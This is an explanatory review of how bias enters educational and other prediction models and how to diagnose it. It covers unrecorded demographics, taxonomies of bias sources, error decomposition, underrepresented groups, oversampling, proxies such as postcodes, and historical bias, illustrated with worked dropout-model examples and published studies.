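Finding the group with the largest weighted gap is also difficult. Kearns and colleagues proved that no fast method is likely to succeed in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods can often do it in practice. In their procedure, one program repeatedly searches for the worst-treated group and another adjusts the model in response. It worked on a data set with 18 protected traits. People still had to choose those traits, because the procedure can check combinations of the traits it is given but can't determine which traits should be protected.

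### When nobody has recorded the group

Researchers often cannot compare groups because the data do not show who belongs to each one. In *Who's learning?*, Paquette, Li and colleagues (2020) surveyed 385 papers published from 2015 to 2019 in the main journal and conference of educational data mining, the field that builds many of these models. They judged that students' demographic characteristics could have mattered in 288 of the papers.

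| What the paper reported about students | Share of the 288 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one characteristic | 72% |
| Education level | 59% |
| Location | 43% |
| Gender | 25% |
| Age | 19% |
| Race or ethnicity | 9% |
| Socioeconomic status | 5% |

Baker and Hawn cite this survey as showing that most papers don't mention demographics even in summary. The 72% figure contradicts that, but the claim is true of gender and race, which matter more for bias than grade level. Only five papers, or 2%, used demographic information to test whether a model worked for different groups. Another 21 used it as a model input, which may improve predictions but doesn't show whether they are equally good for all groups.

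No later count of the same kind appears to exist. The closest is the survey by Švábenský and colleagues, which covered papers from 2020 to 2024 at three conferences. Of the 172 open data sets, 49 did not indicate a country or continent and 36 had no clear education level. At least 56 came from the United States, more than from all other named countries combined. The survey did not count how many data sets recorded race or gender, so it can't show whether that reporting has improved.

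Privacy is one reason for the missing data. If a class has only one Indigenous girl, a data set that lists ethnicity and gender identifies her even without a name. Ethics boards often treat demographic data as risky, so researchers can save themselves trouble by not collecting any. Companies also have a reason not to look for bias in their own products, because publishing evidence of it may bring bad press or a lawsuit.

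Privacy law can also stop developers from collecting such data. But the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to more systems.

Some researchers estimate group membership instead. Stinar and colleagues had no reading scores, so they used a model that predicts reading ability from a student's first few interactions with MATHia, and classed the lowest quarter as weaker readers. That made the study possible, but errors in the estimate also affect the comparison. If the model misclassified some students at random, the two groups would look more alike than strong and weak readers really are.

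Researchers can test a language model for bias by stating a person's group in the question. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) used 900 short descriptions of students and varied only the stated background. Each description appeared with no label and with 14 different labels for race and gender, social class or immigrant origin. All six models tested gave biased answers, and the disparities were nearly three times as large when the descriptions were vague. This method needs no private records, but it only measures how a label changes a model's answers. A model that predicts dropout without receiving such labels could still miss more students from one group than another.

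## The routes into the pipeline and how to tell them apart

An audit that finds a gap between two groups does not show what caused it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. The model had too few examples of women, so it improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks. The other trains a model to pick lab technicians from their CVs, using people's ratings of candidates as the labels. It rates women as suitable much less often than men. He adds more women to the data too, but nothing changes, because the raters marked women down in the new records as well.

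### Three classifications

Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) sort bias by when it arises. Preexisting bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the system. Technical bias comes from limits or choices in the design. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, for example because its users differ from the people the designers had in mind.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) classifies only problems in the data. It defines statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it is. The mismatch can come from sampling. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan, so its records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The mismatch can also come from measurement, as when credit records leave out loans that immigrants repaid to informal lenders.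 Societal bias is present when the data are accurate but record unjust social arrangements.

Statistical and societal bias can overlap. If police arrest members of one race more readily for the same conduct, the disparity is unjust and makes arrests a poor measure of crime. Perfect measurement would remove the statistical problem, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the societal problem would remain, since crime rates also reflect how a society defines crime.

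Suresh and Guttag's list is the most detailed, with seven sources of harm arranged by stage. Most of the examples below come from Baker and Hawn or from Eynon's *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they record leads the model to harmful results | A careers program rarely suggests engineering to girls because few engineers are women |
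| Representation bias | The training data contain too few people from part of the population | A poor city school uses a model trained on well-off suburban children |
| Measurement bias | A variable or label measures its target badly, or differently across groups | A model relies on dyslexia diagnoses, which are more common in some social classes than others |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups in which the same inputs mean different things | One emotion detector serves urban, suburban and rural students |
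| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens a gap | Developers shrink a model, and it loses accuracy on rare cases |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the people the model will be used on | A company tests a model at one university and sells it to many |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | A school turns a detector of disengagement into a way of grading participation |

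The four main routes by which bias enters a trained system correspond to four of these sources. The match with Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories is approximate, because a single problem can have more than one origin.

| Route | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Mitchell and colleagues | Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples from a group | Technical, or emergent if the users change | Statistical (sampling) | Representation |
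| Accurate records of an unequal past | Preexisting | Societal | Historical |
| Labels that mis-measure a group | Preexisting or technical | Statistical (measurement) | Measurement |
| Choices in testing and selecting models | Technical | Not a data problem | Evaluation |
| *Outside the four:* one model for unlike groups | Technical | Not a data problem | Aggregation |
| *Outside the four:* other training choices | Technical | Not a data problem | Learning |
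| *Outside the four:* use for another purpose | Emergent | Not a data problem | Deployment |

### Causes outside the four routes

Aggregation can hurt every group. Baker and Hawn cite detectors of student emotion that were trained on urban, suburban and rural students together and worked worse for all three groups than detectors trained on each group alone. More data from the same mixture would not necessarily have helped, because the problem was the mixing. Training a separate model for each group avoids the mixing but leaves each model with fewer records to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) tried this in preliminary tests for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* and found that errors rose in both groups they studied.

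Training choices can also widen the accuracy gap between groups, even when the data stay the same. Suresh and Guttag describe research on differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's record. It also reduces the influence of unusual records, so the model becomes less accurate for underrepresented groups. Removing parameters to make a model smaller has a similar effect, because the smaller model keeps the most common patterns.

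Misuse after deployment is different because the model need not change. As with dropout flags, the harm from a mistake depends on how people use the output. A detector might wrongly rate attentive students as disengaged twice as often in one group as in another. This does little harm if a teacher just asks how the work is going, but students lose marks if the school uses the ratings for participation grades. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, so repeating the original test would not reveal the new harm. Similarly, some courts have used criminal risk scores to help set the length of sentences, although the scores were designed to predict future offences.

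The developer may never learn of the new use. In education, for example, a company often builds the model and a school or district applies it. Suresh and Guttag suggest interfaces that show users how uncertain a prediction is, which may reduce overconfidence. Such an interface would not stop a school from grading students with the wrong tool. To prevent that, the school needs a rule about what the scores can be used for.

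### More points of entry in language models

A college's dropout model usually has one round of training, while a tutoring program built on a large language model has several, often run by different organisations. Lee, Hicke, Yu, Brooks and Kizilcec have mapped the life cycle of large language models in education. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) summarises their account as showing that bias can enter at many stages, from the collection of training data to evaluation, and that existing inequities compound it. Adapting the model for schools leaves some biases from earlier stages in place and may add new ones.

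Suppose a company builds an AI essay tutor by training a general model further on essays that teachers have marked, then connecting it to a library of texts that it searches before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). The general model may already associate some dialects with poor writing. The teachers may have marked some groups more harshly, and the library may hold few texts from some cultures. The company controls only the marked essays and the library, and may have no access to the data used to train the general model.

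*Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) separates intrinsic bias, which a model acquires in pretraining, from extrinsic bias, which shows in its performance on a particular task. An association between doctors and men is intrinsic. Detecting extrinsic bias requires testing the model on the task itself. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024) did this by examining over 17,000 explanations that models wrote or chose for different kinds of students. All the leading models tested showed similar biases, largest for income and disability and smallest for sex and race, so a developer who tested only for sex and race would have missed the largest ones.

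### Splitting a gap into three parts

Knowing the possible causes does not tell a developer which one is at work. Chen and colleagues offer a partial test. They show that a group's error rate is the sum of three parts:

error = noise + statistical bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible use of the available variables. Two students can have identical records, and one leaves while the other stays. Statistical bias is the extra error that arises because the model's typical prediction, across many possible training samples, differs from the best one. This usually means that the model is too simple. Variance is the extra error that arises because a different sample of past students would have produced a different model. (For yes-or-no predictions the sums include weights, since a change of sample sometimes corrects a prediction that is usually wrong.)

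The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in each part. In the running example, the model is wrong about 16% of group A and 8% of group B. Suppose those errors divide as follows:

| Part | Group A | Group B | Difference | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% | 6% | 4 points | Better variables |
| Statistical bias | 4% | 1% | 3 points | A richer model |
| Variance | 2% | 1% | 1 point | More records |
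| Total | 16% | 8% | 8 points | |

*Would more data close the gap?* The college can train the model on larger and larger shares of its records and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that such curves fit this formula well, where n is the number of records:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The constants α and β describe how fast the error falls, and δ is the floor that no amount of similar data can lower. In the table, group A's floor is 14%. If β were 0.5, quadrupling the records would halve the 2 percentage points above the floor, lowering the error only from 16% to 15%.

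*Would a more flexible model close the gap?* The college can compare a simple model with a more flexible one. Noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels out of the comparison. Yu and colleagues' weighted sum and decision trees performed almost equally well on their university data. This suggests a more complex model would not have done much better, though the two they tried could have missed the same pattern.

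*Would better variables close the gap?* If neither more data nor a richer model helps, the rest of the gap is probably due to noise. The college can then look for which kinds of students have the largest gap. If they are part-time students, it might start asking about working hours and childcare. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because outcomes are harder to predict in a group where 40% drop out than in one where 20% do. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap without new information only by predicting less well than it could for at least one group.

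They tried the method on three data sets. When they predicted income from 32,561 census records, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Their curves implied that even unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap was widest among managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men, so a more detailed description of managers' jobs might have helped. When they predicted ratings from book reviews, by contrast, the curves suggested that more data on authors whose gender was less represented could remove the gap completely.

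The third data set, of intensive-care patients in one hospital, shows the risk of guessing the cause of unequal error from group size. White patients made up 71% of the sample but did not get the most accurate predictions. Hispanic and black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, yet the model's error differed greatly between them.

A college would rarely get figures as neat as those in the table. Retraining on different samples gives a good estimate of variance, but noise and statistical bias are hard to separate when a model has many variables.

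None of these tests can detect a wrong label, which is a more serious limit. All three parts measure error against the recorded answer. Suppose 50 of the 400 recorded dropouts in group A had actually transferred to another college. A model that flagged all 50 would be scored as making 50 correct predictions, and more records of the same kind would only make it better at repeating the mistake. Chen and colleagues excluded historical bias in labels from their study. Baker and Hawn warn that when labels are biased against a group, it is hard to be confident that the model is not. To find such errors, the college would need outside evidence, such as enrolment records from other colleges.

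### The dispute over whether bias is a data problem

In June 2020, a program called PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. PULSE searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that would look like the input when blurred, so it does not recover the lost detail. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained the result on Twitter: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and LeCun wrote that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

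Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied that harms could not be reduced to dataset bias. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange and the many replies. One reply pointed to the loss function, since different ways of penalising error produce different answers from the same data. Suppose 80% of faces have the value 0 for some feature and 20% have the value 1. The single guess that minimises average squared error is 0.2, while the guess that minimises average absolute error is 0.

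The best evidence about PULSE itself came from the artist Mario Klingemann. According to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture. The training data had not changed, so it could not fully explain the bias. But a few pictures cannot show how much the search method contributed, and PULSE's creators still thought the data was the likely source.

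LeCun said he had not meant that data were the only cause, and listed five: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people use the system. But he still considered data the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves designers less to get wrong. He argued that choosing one type of network over another would not in itself bias a system against certain people. He preferred to fix bias by showing the model equal numbers of examples from each category. Another researcher replied that this was also an algorithmic choice.

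Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that models do not simply reflect their data, and that changing a model's design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine?* explains Hooker's argument that to repair the data, developers must know in advance which traits matter and have complete, reliable records of them. In educational data mining, for example, few papers report students' race. Hooker therefore asks developers to consider design choices such as how long to train, which can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups.

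The evidence supports part of each position. The experiments with privacy and smaller models show that design can widen a gap when the data stay fixed. But these design choices mostly harm groups that were already rare in the data, so better data might have prevented some of the damage, and Chen and colleagues' results show that collecting more can work. Data and design interact, so the question of which one is "the" cause may have no answer. A developer can still ask which change would help most for the money, and the learning curves are one way to find out.

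### Stages or decisions

One reply to LeCun was that PULSE's researchers had made dozens of decisions, and that different ones could have led to a better result. Ferrero and Gewerc Barujel (2019) take a similar view in *Algorithmic Driven Decision-Making Systems in Education*. They draw on activity theory, which studies tools as part of what people do together under shared rules and a division of labour. They argue that an algorithm reflects the practices of the people around it and is not biased in itself. They name five sources of bias: theory, method, interpretation, loss of context and training data.

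This changes what an investigator looks for. When a college counts transfers as dropouts, an investigator using Suresh and Guttag's list would identify a measurement problem. One using Ferrero and Gewerc Barujel's approach would also ask who chose that definition, what rules they were following and who can change it. A software company may have copied the definition from a government form, and the college's advisers may know that it is wrong but have no way to correct it. Baker and Hawn conclude that finding the stage where bias arose is only part of reducing it.

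Looking at decisions still leaves a need for technical diagnosis, because everyone involved may want to help group A and not know whether to buy more records, replace the model or ask students different questions. The heart-attack researcher could fix her problem by finding more patients' records, but her colleague needs raters to judge technicians differently, or a label that does not depend on their ratings.

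## Too few examples from a group

Underrepresentation, the problem with the heart-attack model, can harm a group in two ways. If the group follows a different pattern from everyone else, a model that minimises average error will fit the majority. And if the data includes only a few members of the group, what the model learns about the group depends on who those members happen to be.

### A rule that suits the majority

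Suppose a college has records of 1,000 online students, and its early-warning system flags anyone who logs in fewer than a certain number of times in the first month. For 950 of them, logging in rarely suggests they are losing interest. The other 50 have poor internet connections and download a week's material at a time, so they may log in only five times and still be doing well. The table gives the number of wrong predictions at three thresholds.

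| Flag students with fewer than | Errors among the 950 | Errors among the 50 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 logins | 95 (10%) | 20 (40%) | 115 |
| 7 logins | 133 (14%) | 12 (24%) | 145 |
| 4 logins | 190 (20%) | 5 (10%) | 195 |

Training would select a threshold of 10 logins, which gives the fewest total errors of any single threshold but misclassifies 40% of the smaller group. Separate thresholds of 10 for the majority and 4 for the minority would cut the total to 100 errors, with an error rate of 10% in both groups.

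More data of the same kind would not change the choice. With 9,500 and 500 students, every error count would be ten times as large, and 10 logins would still give the fewest errors in total. The college needs a model that can treat students with the same number of logins differently, for example by also using a variable for connection quality.

### Estimates that depend on a few people

To set a separate threshold for the 50 students, the college has to estimate how often they drop out. When a rate p comes from a sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is:

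margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 20% of students drop out, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for the 950 students and 11 points for the 50. But the college needs the dropout rate among students who log in rarely, and the smaller group may have only ten of them. The margin is then about 25 points, so another year's students could easily lead to a different threshold. More records help, even if the group's share stays at 5%. With 500 students in the smaller group, the margin for its overall dropout rate would fall to 3.5 points.

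In *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker used the records of 14,706 students at a large public university in the southern United States to predict who would graduate within six years. Only 44 of the students were American Indian. The researchers trained five types of model on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, which would have left about nine American Indian students in the test data.

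The models had an AUC of about 0.80 for all students but 0.66 for American Indian students, with a standard error of 0.18. When the researchers trained models on American Indian students alone, the AUC varied by type of model from 0.46, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86, which is better than any model achieved for the whole university.

This study's evidence is too weak to show that a model works poorly for indigenous learners, though Baker and Hawn later cited it as an example of that. The standard error was 0.18, so the true AUC for this group could easily be 0.80 too, and Anderson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about groups this small. The clearest disadvantage they found was for white students, the largest group. The models wrongly predicted graduation 3 to 4 percentage points more often for white students than for others, so white students were more likely to miss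 out on help.

Even testing a model on all 44 American Indian students would give only a rough estimate of its accuracy for that group. If it were right about 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so its true accuracy for such students could be anywhere from 68% to 92%. For all 14,706 students, the margin would be under 1 point. The data covered full-time first-time students from seven years of autumn admissions, so the university had not drawn an unfair sample. A sample can match the population exactly, or even include all of it, and still have too few members of a group. Suresh and Guttag give a similar example of a medical data set of adults aged 18 to 40, in which pregnant people might make up only 5%.

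### How much do patterns differ?

Underrepresentation matters less when a group follows the same patterns as everyone else, and studies of educational software disagree about how often this happens.

Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2014) found that the detectors of student emotion mentioned earlier did worse when trained on a mixture of urban, suburban and rural students, and that detectors trained on one of these groups did not always work for the others. In *On the limits of algorithmic prediction across the globe*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem between countries. They used data from the 2015 round of PISA, an international survey that tests 15-year-olds at school, to train a model on 5,712 American students to identify the top tenth in science. Then they applied it to students in all 65 countries in their data.

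Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of top students whom the model identifies and the share of other students whom it correctly leaves out. The model scored 71.6% in the United States and 74% in Sweden, but 50% in Indonesia, the same as guessing. Its accuracy correlated strongly (0.86) with countries' scores on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income.

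Li and colleagues trained a separate model in each country and found that the accuracy of these local models was unrelated to the country's level of development, so students in poorer countries did not appear to be harder to predict. Enjoyment of science and personal ambition predicted high achievement in the United States but mattered less in developing countries, where eating dinner and having access to computers for learning mattered more. The way the researchers handled missing data may also have contributed to the American model's failure. They filled in missing answers abroad with the typical American answer, to imitate a country that adopts a foreign model without local data.

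Other models have been about as accurate in a new setting as in the one they were trained on. In *Modeling Classroom Discourse*, Samei, Olney and colleagues trained models to recognise two kinds of teachers' questions: open questions with no pre-scripted answer, and questions that build on something a student has said. For both kinds, models trained on urban classrooms were 62% accurate in non-urban ones, and models trained on non-urban classrooms were 60% to 63% accurate in urban ones. But each group had more than 10,000 questions, and the models were not very accurate in either setting. About half of the questions were open, so guessing would have been right about half the time, and the models' accuracy had little room to fall.

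*Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset* (Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello, 2019) gives stronger evidence that the problem is not general, because it also covers emotion detectors. The data came from 69,174 students on an online mathematics platform. Detectors trained on one group of students worked about equally well for the others, and training a detector for each group gave only a small advantage. Detectors trained on fewer than 1,500 examples were too unstable to show whether a model would work for another group. In a small study, this instability can therefore look like a real difference between groups.

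### Equal numbers, unequal scores

Giving each group the same number of examples does not guarantee equal performance either. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) studied software that scores spoken English from 1 to 4, and collected responses from 742 test-takers for each of six native languages. Among test-takers who had received the same score from human raters, the software scored native Japanese speakers about a third of a point lower than native Spanish speakers, and native German speakers 0.16 points higher than native Spanish speakers.

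The researchers then trained a separate model for each native language. On average, the machine's scores for each group were now not significantly too high or too low. But among people with the same human score, the gap between native languages widened. Native language now explained 13.5% of the variation in their scoring errors, up from 6.2%.

This happened because an imperfect model pulls its predictions towards the average of its training data. The average human score was 3.35 for German speakers and 2.29 for Japanese speakers. If a German speaker and a Japanese speaker both deserve a 3, the German model will tend to score too high and the Japanese model too low. This is unfair to the Japanese speaker in a test that compares people from different countries.

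Loukina and colleagues had more success narrowing this gap by removing variables that differed between native languages among equally proficient speakers. That left 34 of the 77 variables and reduced the figure from 6.2% to 3.0%, but the scores became slightly less accurate and the gap in whole-group averages grew.

### Changing a group's share and nothing else

These studies compared groups that differed in many ways besides their share of the data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied only that share in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained models to detect 14 diseases from chest X-rays, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Every training set had 48,568 images, with the same number of cases of each disease for men and women. The researchers repeated the experiment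 20 times.

Models trained only on men were less accurate for women, and vice versa. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training data, results for that sex were significantly less accurate on average than with a balanced set. Balancing the data barely reduced accuracy for the other sex. A model trained on half men and half women was not significantly worse for men than one trained on men alone. Larrazabal and colleagues found the same tendency with two other model designs and a second collection of X-rays. They attributed it to anatomical differences visible in the images.

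Later experiments have given more mixed results. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) cite two studies in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as women's share of the data rose. They ran their own tests on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, raising a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Some groups did not benefit. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when trained on none of their images as when trained only on their images. But a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

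The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Larrazabal and colleagues began with a model trained on everyday photographs. Alloula and colleagues began with one trained on a random part of the same medical data, so their "0%" meant no further examples of a group rather than none at all.

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the training data matters when the starting model represents that group very differently from others. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. If images of older and younger patients with the same disease produce similar lists, what the model learns from one group will apply to the other. The researchers proved a version of this for models in which only the last step is retrained, and found the expected correlation in their data. Being rare in the earlier data or having poor results at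 the start did not reliably predict which groups would benefit. A hospital could compare the lists for different groups before paying for more images.

### Why groups go missing

Some people are missing from the data because they never reach the place where it is collected. PISA does not cover 15-year-olds who have left school, and a tutoring program collects no data from schools that can't afford it. Baker and Hawn note that students with less access to learning technology contribute less data, so the technology may work less well for them when they do get it. In a medical example from Suresh and Guttag, the only records of an infectious disease come from people who seemed ill enough to need further tests. Data also go out of date, so records that represented Boston 30 years ago may not represent it now.

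Another reason is that surveys as detailed as PISA are expensive. According to audits cited by Li and colleagues, 80% of data sets in education research come from the United States. Free data from the internet have similar gaps. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled images in ImageNet came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on ImageNet were worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from India and Pakistan.

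Differences in who consents can also skew a sample. If members of one group have reason to distrust a college, more of them may refuse to share their records. Pressing them to agree would make the data more complete but treat them worse. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) warns that targeted collection can subject people to unwanted surveillance or bypass their consent.

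Developers of language models can also remove a group's text after collecting it, because they usually filter out web pages that seem offensive or badly written. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined one widely used collection, C4, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). C4's creators had deleted every page containing any word on a banned list. This removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white American English. Software assigned the dialect labels, so the figures are uncertain, but the differences are large.

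Many developers now use trained models to judge a page's quality instead of relying only on word lists. In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters on websites whose owners had described themselves. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and filters meant to keep only English text could overlook English from some parts of the world. Collecting more pages would not fix this if the same filter deleted them.

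### Collecting more examples

The most direct remedy is to collect more data from the group. Rolf and colleagues describe its effect with a formula similar to the learning curve in the previous section, but with separate terms for the group's own records and for all records:

group's error = a × (group's records)^(−p) + b × (all records)^(−q) + δ

As before, δ is the error that no amount of similar data can remove. The constant a determines how much the group gains from its own records, and b determines how much it gains from everyone's. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5, p and q are both 0.5, and δ is 10%. A group with 50 of 1,000 records then has an error of 25.7%. Adding 150 records from other groups lowers the error only to 25.6%, while adding 150 from the group itself lowers it to 18.5%.

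Rolf and colleagues also proved that if these constants are the same for all groups, training data that *overrepresent* minorities produce the most accurate model overall, because the first few hundred records from a small group improve accuracy more than the last few hundred from a large one. With the constants above, a college that could collect only 1,000 records should take about 12% of them from a group that makes up 5% of its students.

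After an audit of face analysis systems found high error rates for some groups, companies collected more images of those groups and reduced the errors, often improving overall accuracy too.

### Reusing the examples there are

When new data are unavailable, developers often oversample, repeating a small group's records during training. Giving those records more weight has much the same effect. In the login example, repeating the 50 students' records until they numbered 950 would make training select a threshold of 4. The smaller group would then have 15 fewer errors and the larger group 95 more. A college could reasonably accept this trade-off if the errors in the smaller group did much more harm, but a model that could apply both thresholds would avoid it.

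Oversampling cannot make the estimates more stable, because 950 copied records still describe only 50 people. Any oddity among those 50 now has 19 times the influence. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, giving underrepresented groups extra weight helped them, but less than starting with better-balanced data.

Developers can also generate artificial records instead of copying real ones, but these depend on what the developers already know about the group. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Augmentation on Predictive Model Performance* (2024) cites a review by Käser and Alexandron which found that simulated students usually represent only a few thinking skills and leave out other influences on learning. Those influences may be the ones that differ between groups.

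### Separate models and shared data

Anderson and colleagues found that training a separate model for each group did not meaningfully help any group. For the 2,091 Asian students, one type of model became worse, with its AUC falling from 0.77 to 0.71. The models relied mostly on grades and completed credits, which may predict graduation in much the same way for everyone. Separate models make more sense when groups are large and their patterns differ greatly, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of countries.

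Universities can instead pool their data. Ten universities with 44 American Indian students each would have 440 in total, reducing the margin of error from 12 points to under 4. This works only if the students' patterns are similar enough across universities, and the skin-image model's poor results on images from an unfamiliar source suggest they may not be. Universities should therefore test a shared model on each institution's students separately as well as on the pooled group.

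### How many examples are enough?

The number of examples needed varies from model to model. Jensen and colleagues' figure of 1,500 applies to emotion detectors on one platform, and some groups in Alloula and colleagues' experiments needed no further examples. Medical statisticians have developed ways to calculate a suitable number in advance. In 2025 Riley, Collins and colleagues published a three-part method for calculating how much data a "fair and precise" model of individual risk needs. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) covers the common problem of incomplete records.

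Checking whether a model performs differently across groups can take far more people than most data sets contain. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of tools that predict patients' risks, estimated that about 8,000 patients per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points in the share of true cases that a model catches. That estimate appears to be too low, since tests in the study's simulations detected the gap only 73% of the time with 8,000 patients per group and 88% of the time with 12,000. None of the 78 groups in the study's test data had 8,000 patients. The median was 308, and the smallest group, black patients without insurance, had 30.

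## Accurate records of an unequal past

If a college's records are complete and correct but describe unfair conditions, more data will not help. Researchers call this problem historical bias, which Baker and Hawn describe as a mismatch between the world as it is and values about how it should be.

Suppose 40% of group A in the running example drop out, compared with 20% of group B, because group A's members went to badly funded schools that could not hire enough maths teachers. The college has a record of every student, and each record correctly shows whether the student dropped out, so better records would not close the gap. Better records would help with label bias, where the recorded answers are wrong more often for one group, or wrong in a different direction.

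A model trained on the college's records will correctly predict that group A is at higher risk. If the college uses those predictions to decide whom to admit, students who have already had worse schooling will lose a college place because of it.

### How training picks up the difference

A model can learn to use group membership without anyone programming it to, because training keeps whatever lowers the average penalty. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the model has no other information about the students. Without group membership as an input, the best prediction is a risk of 30% for everyone, which gives an average penalty (the negative logarithm described in the first section) of 0.611. With group membership, the model predicts 40% for group A and 20% for group B, and the average penalty falls to 0.587.

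Now suppose the developers delete the group variable but keep postcodes. There are 1,000 students in each group, and most of group A lives in the north of the city.

| Home | Group A | Group B | Dropouts | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 360 of 1,000 | 36% |
| South | 200 | 800 | 240 of 1,000 | 24% |

Training uses living in the north as a predictor because it shows that a student probably belongs to group A, even though it does not make anyone drop out in this example. The average score is now 33.6% in group A and 26.4% in group B, so deleting the group variable has narrowed the gap from 20 points to about 7. It has also created new errors. The 200 members of group B in the north get a score of 36% although their group's rate is 20%, and the 200 members of group A in the south get 24% although theirs is 40%. With more proxies, such as the school each student attended,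 the scores would move back towards 40% and 20%.

Lenders judged people by their neighbourhood in much the same way long before machine learning. *Algorithmic discrimination* (Berendt, 2020) describes "redlining", which began in the United States in the 1930s. Surveyors marked certain neighbourhoods, mostly black ones, in red on city maps, and people who lived there paid more for loans or could not get them.

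A proxy can also be part of what it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a model that has no data on sex but learns that maths graduates make good programmers. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that such a model still takes sex into account, because steering boys towards maths and girls away from it is part of how society treats the sexes. If they are right, developers cannot remove sex from the data by deleting the column that records it.

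### Personal background and online activity

A 2020 study led by Renzhe Yu compared the effects of different kinds of student data. It covered 2,093 students in ten online introductory science courses at an American public university. The models predicted whether a student's final grade and average grade over the following year would each be above the class median. One set of variables described personal background, including sex, ethnicity, family income, school grades and admission test scores. Another recorded clicks on the course website, and a third came from a survey about study habits.

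Models that used background data tended to underestimate ethnic minority students, students from low-income families and first-generation students, whose parents had not been to college. Among students who went on to do well, these models wrongly predicted poor results more often for these groups than for their peers. Models that used only click data did not underestimate these groups. They tended instead to overestimate women and, for the following year's grades, Asian, Hispanic and first-generation students. This is probably because clicks don't show when one of two students who are equally active online has less money or more obstacles ahead.

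The researchers suggested that the models with background data were in effect assigning each student the most common result in their group. Removing one variable, such as sex, to protect that group made little difference because disadvantages overlap, so the remaining variables carried much of the same information.

Predictions of course grades were correct 60.2% of the time using clicks alone and 67.0% of the time when background data was added. However, the background data included school grades and test scores, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from demographics.

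### Should developers delete the group variable?

Yu and colleagues tested deletion directly in their later study, the source of the dropout data in the first section. They trained models with and without four variables: sex, ethnic minority status, high financial need and being the first in the family to attend college. For campus students, accuracy was 83.9% either way. For online students, it was 75.8% with the variables and 75.6% without them. The gaps between groups hardly changed either.

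Proxies explain only part of this result, because sex was the only one of the four that could be usefully predicted from the other variables. The main reason seems to be that the four variables were only weakly related to dropping out. Among the campus students used for testing, 17.9% of first-generation students left, compared with 13.5% of others. At a college where the rates were 40% and 20%, including or deleting first-generation status could matter much more.

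The variables did slightly change the order of students on the risk list. With them included, first-generation students on campus moved down the list by an average of 62 places out of 14,275, and other students moved up by 27. Yu and colleagues consider this a small gain in fairness, because the group with the higher dropout rate was rated slightly less risky. They recommend including the variables, partly because leaving them out can be a "colourblind" policy that preserves existing inequality. But if advisers call the students high on the list, those who move down may miss out on that help.

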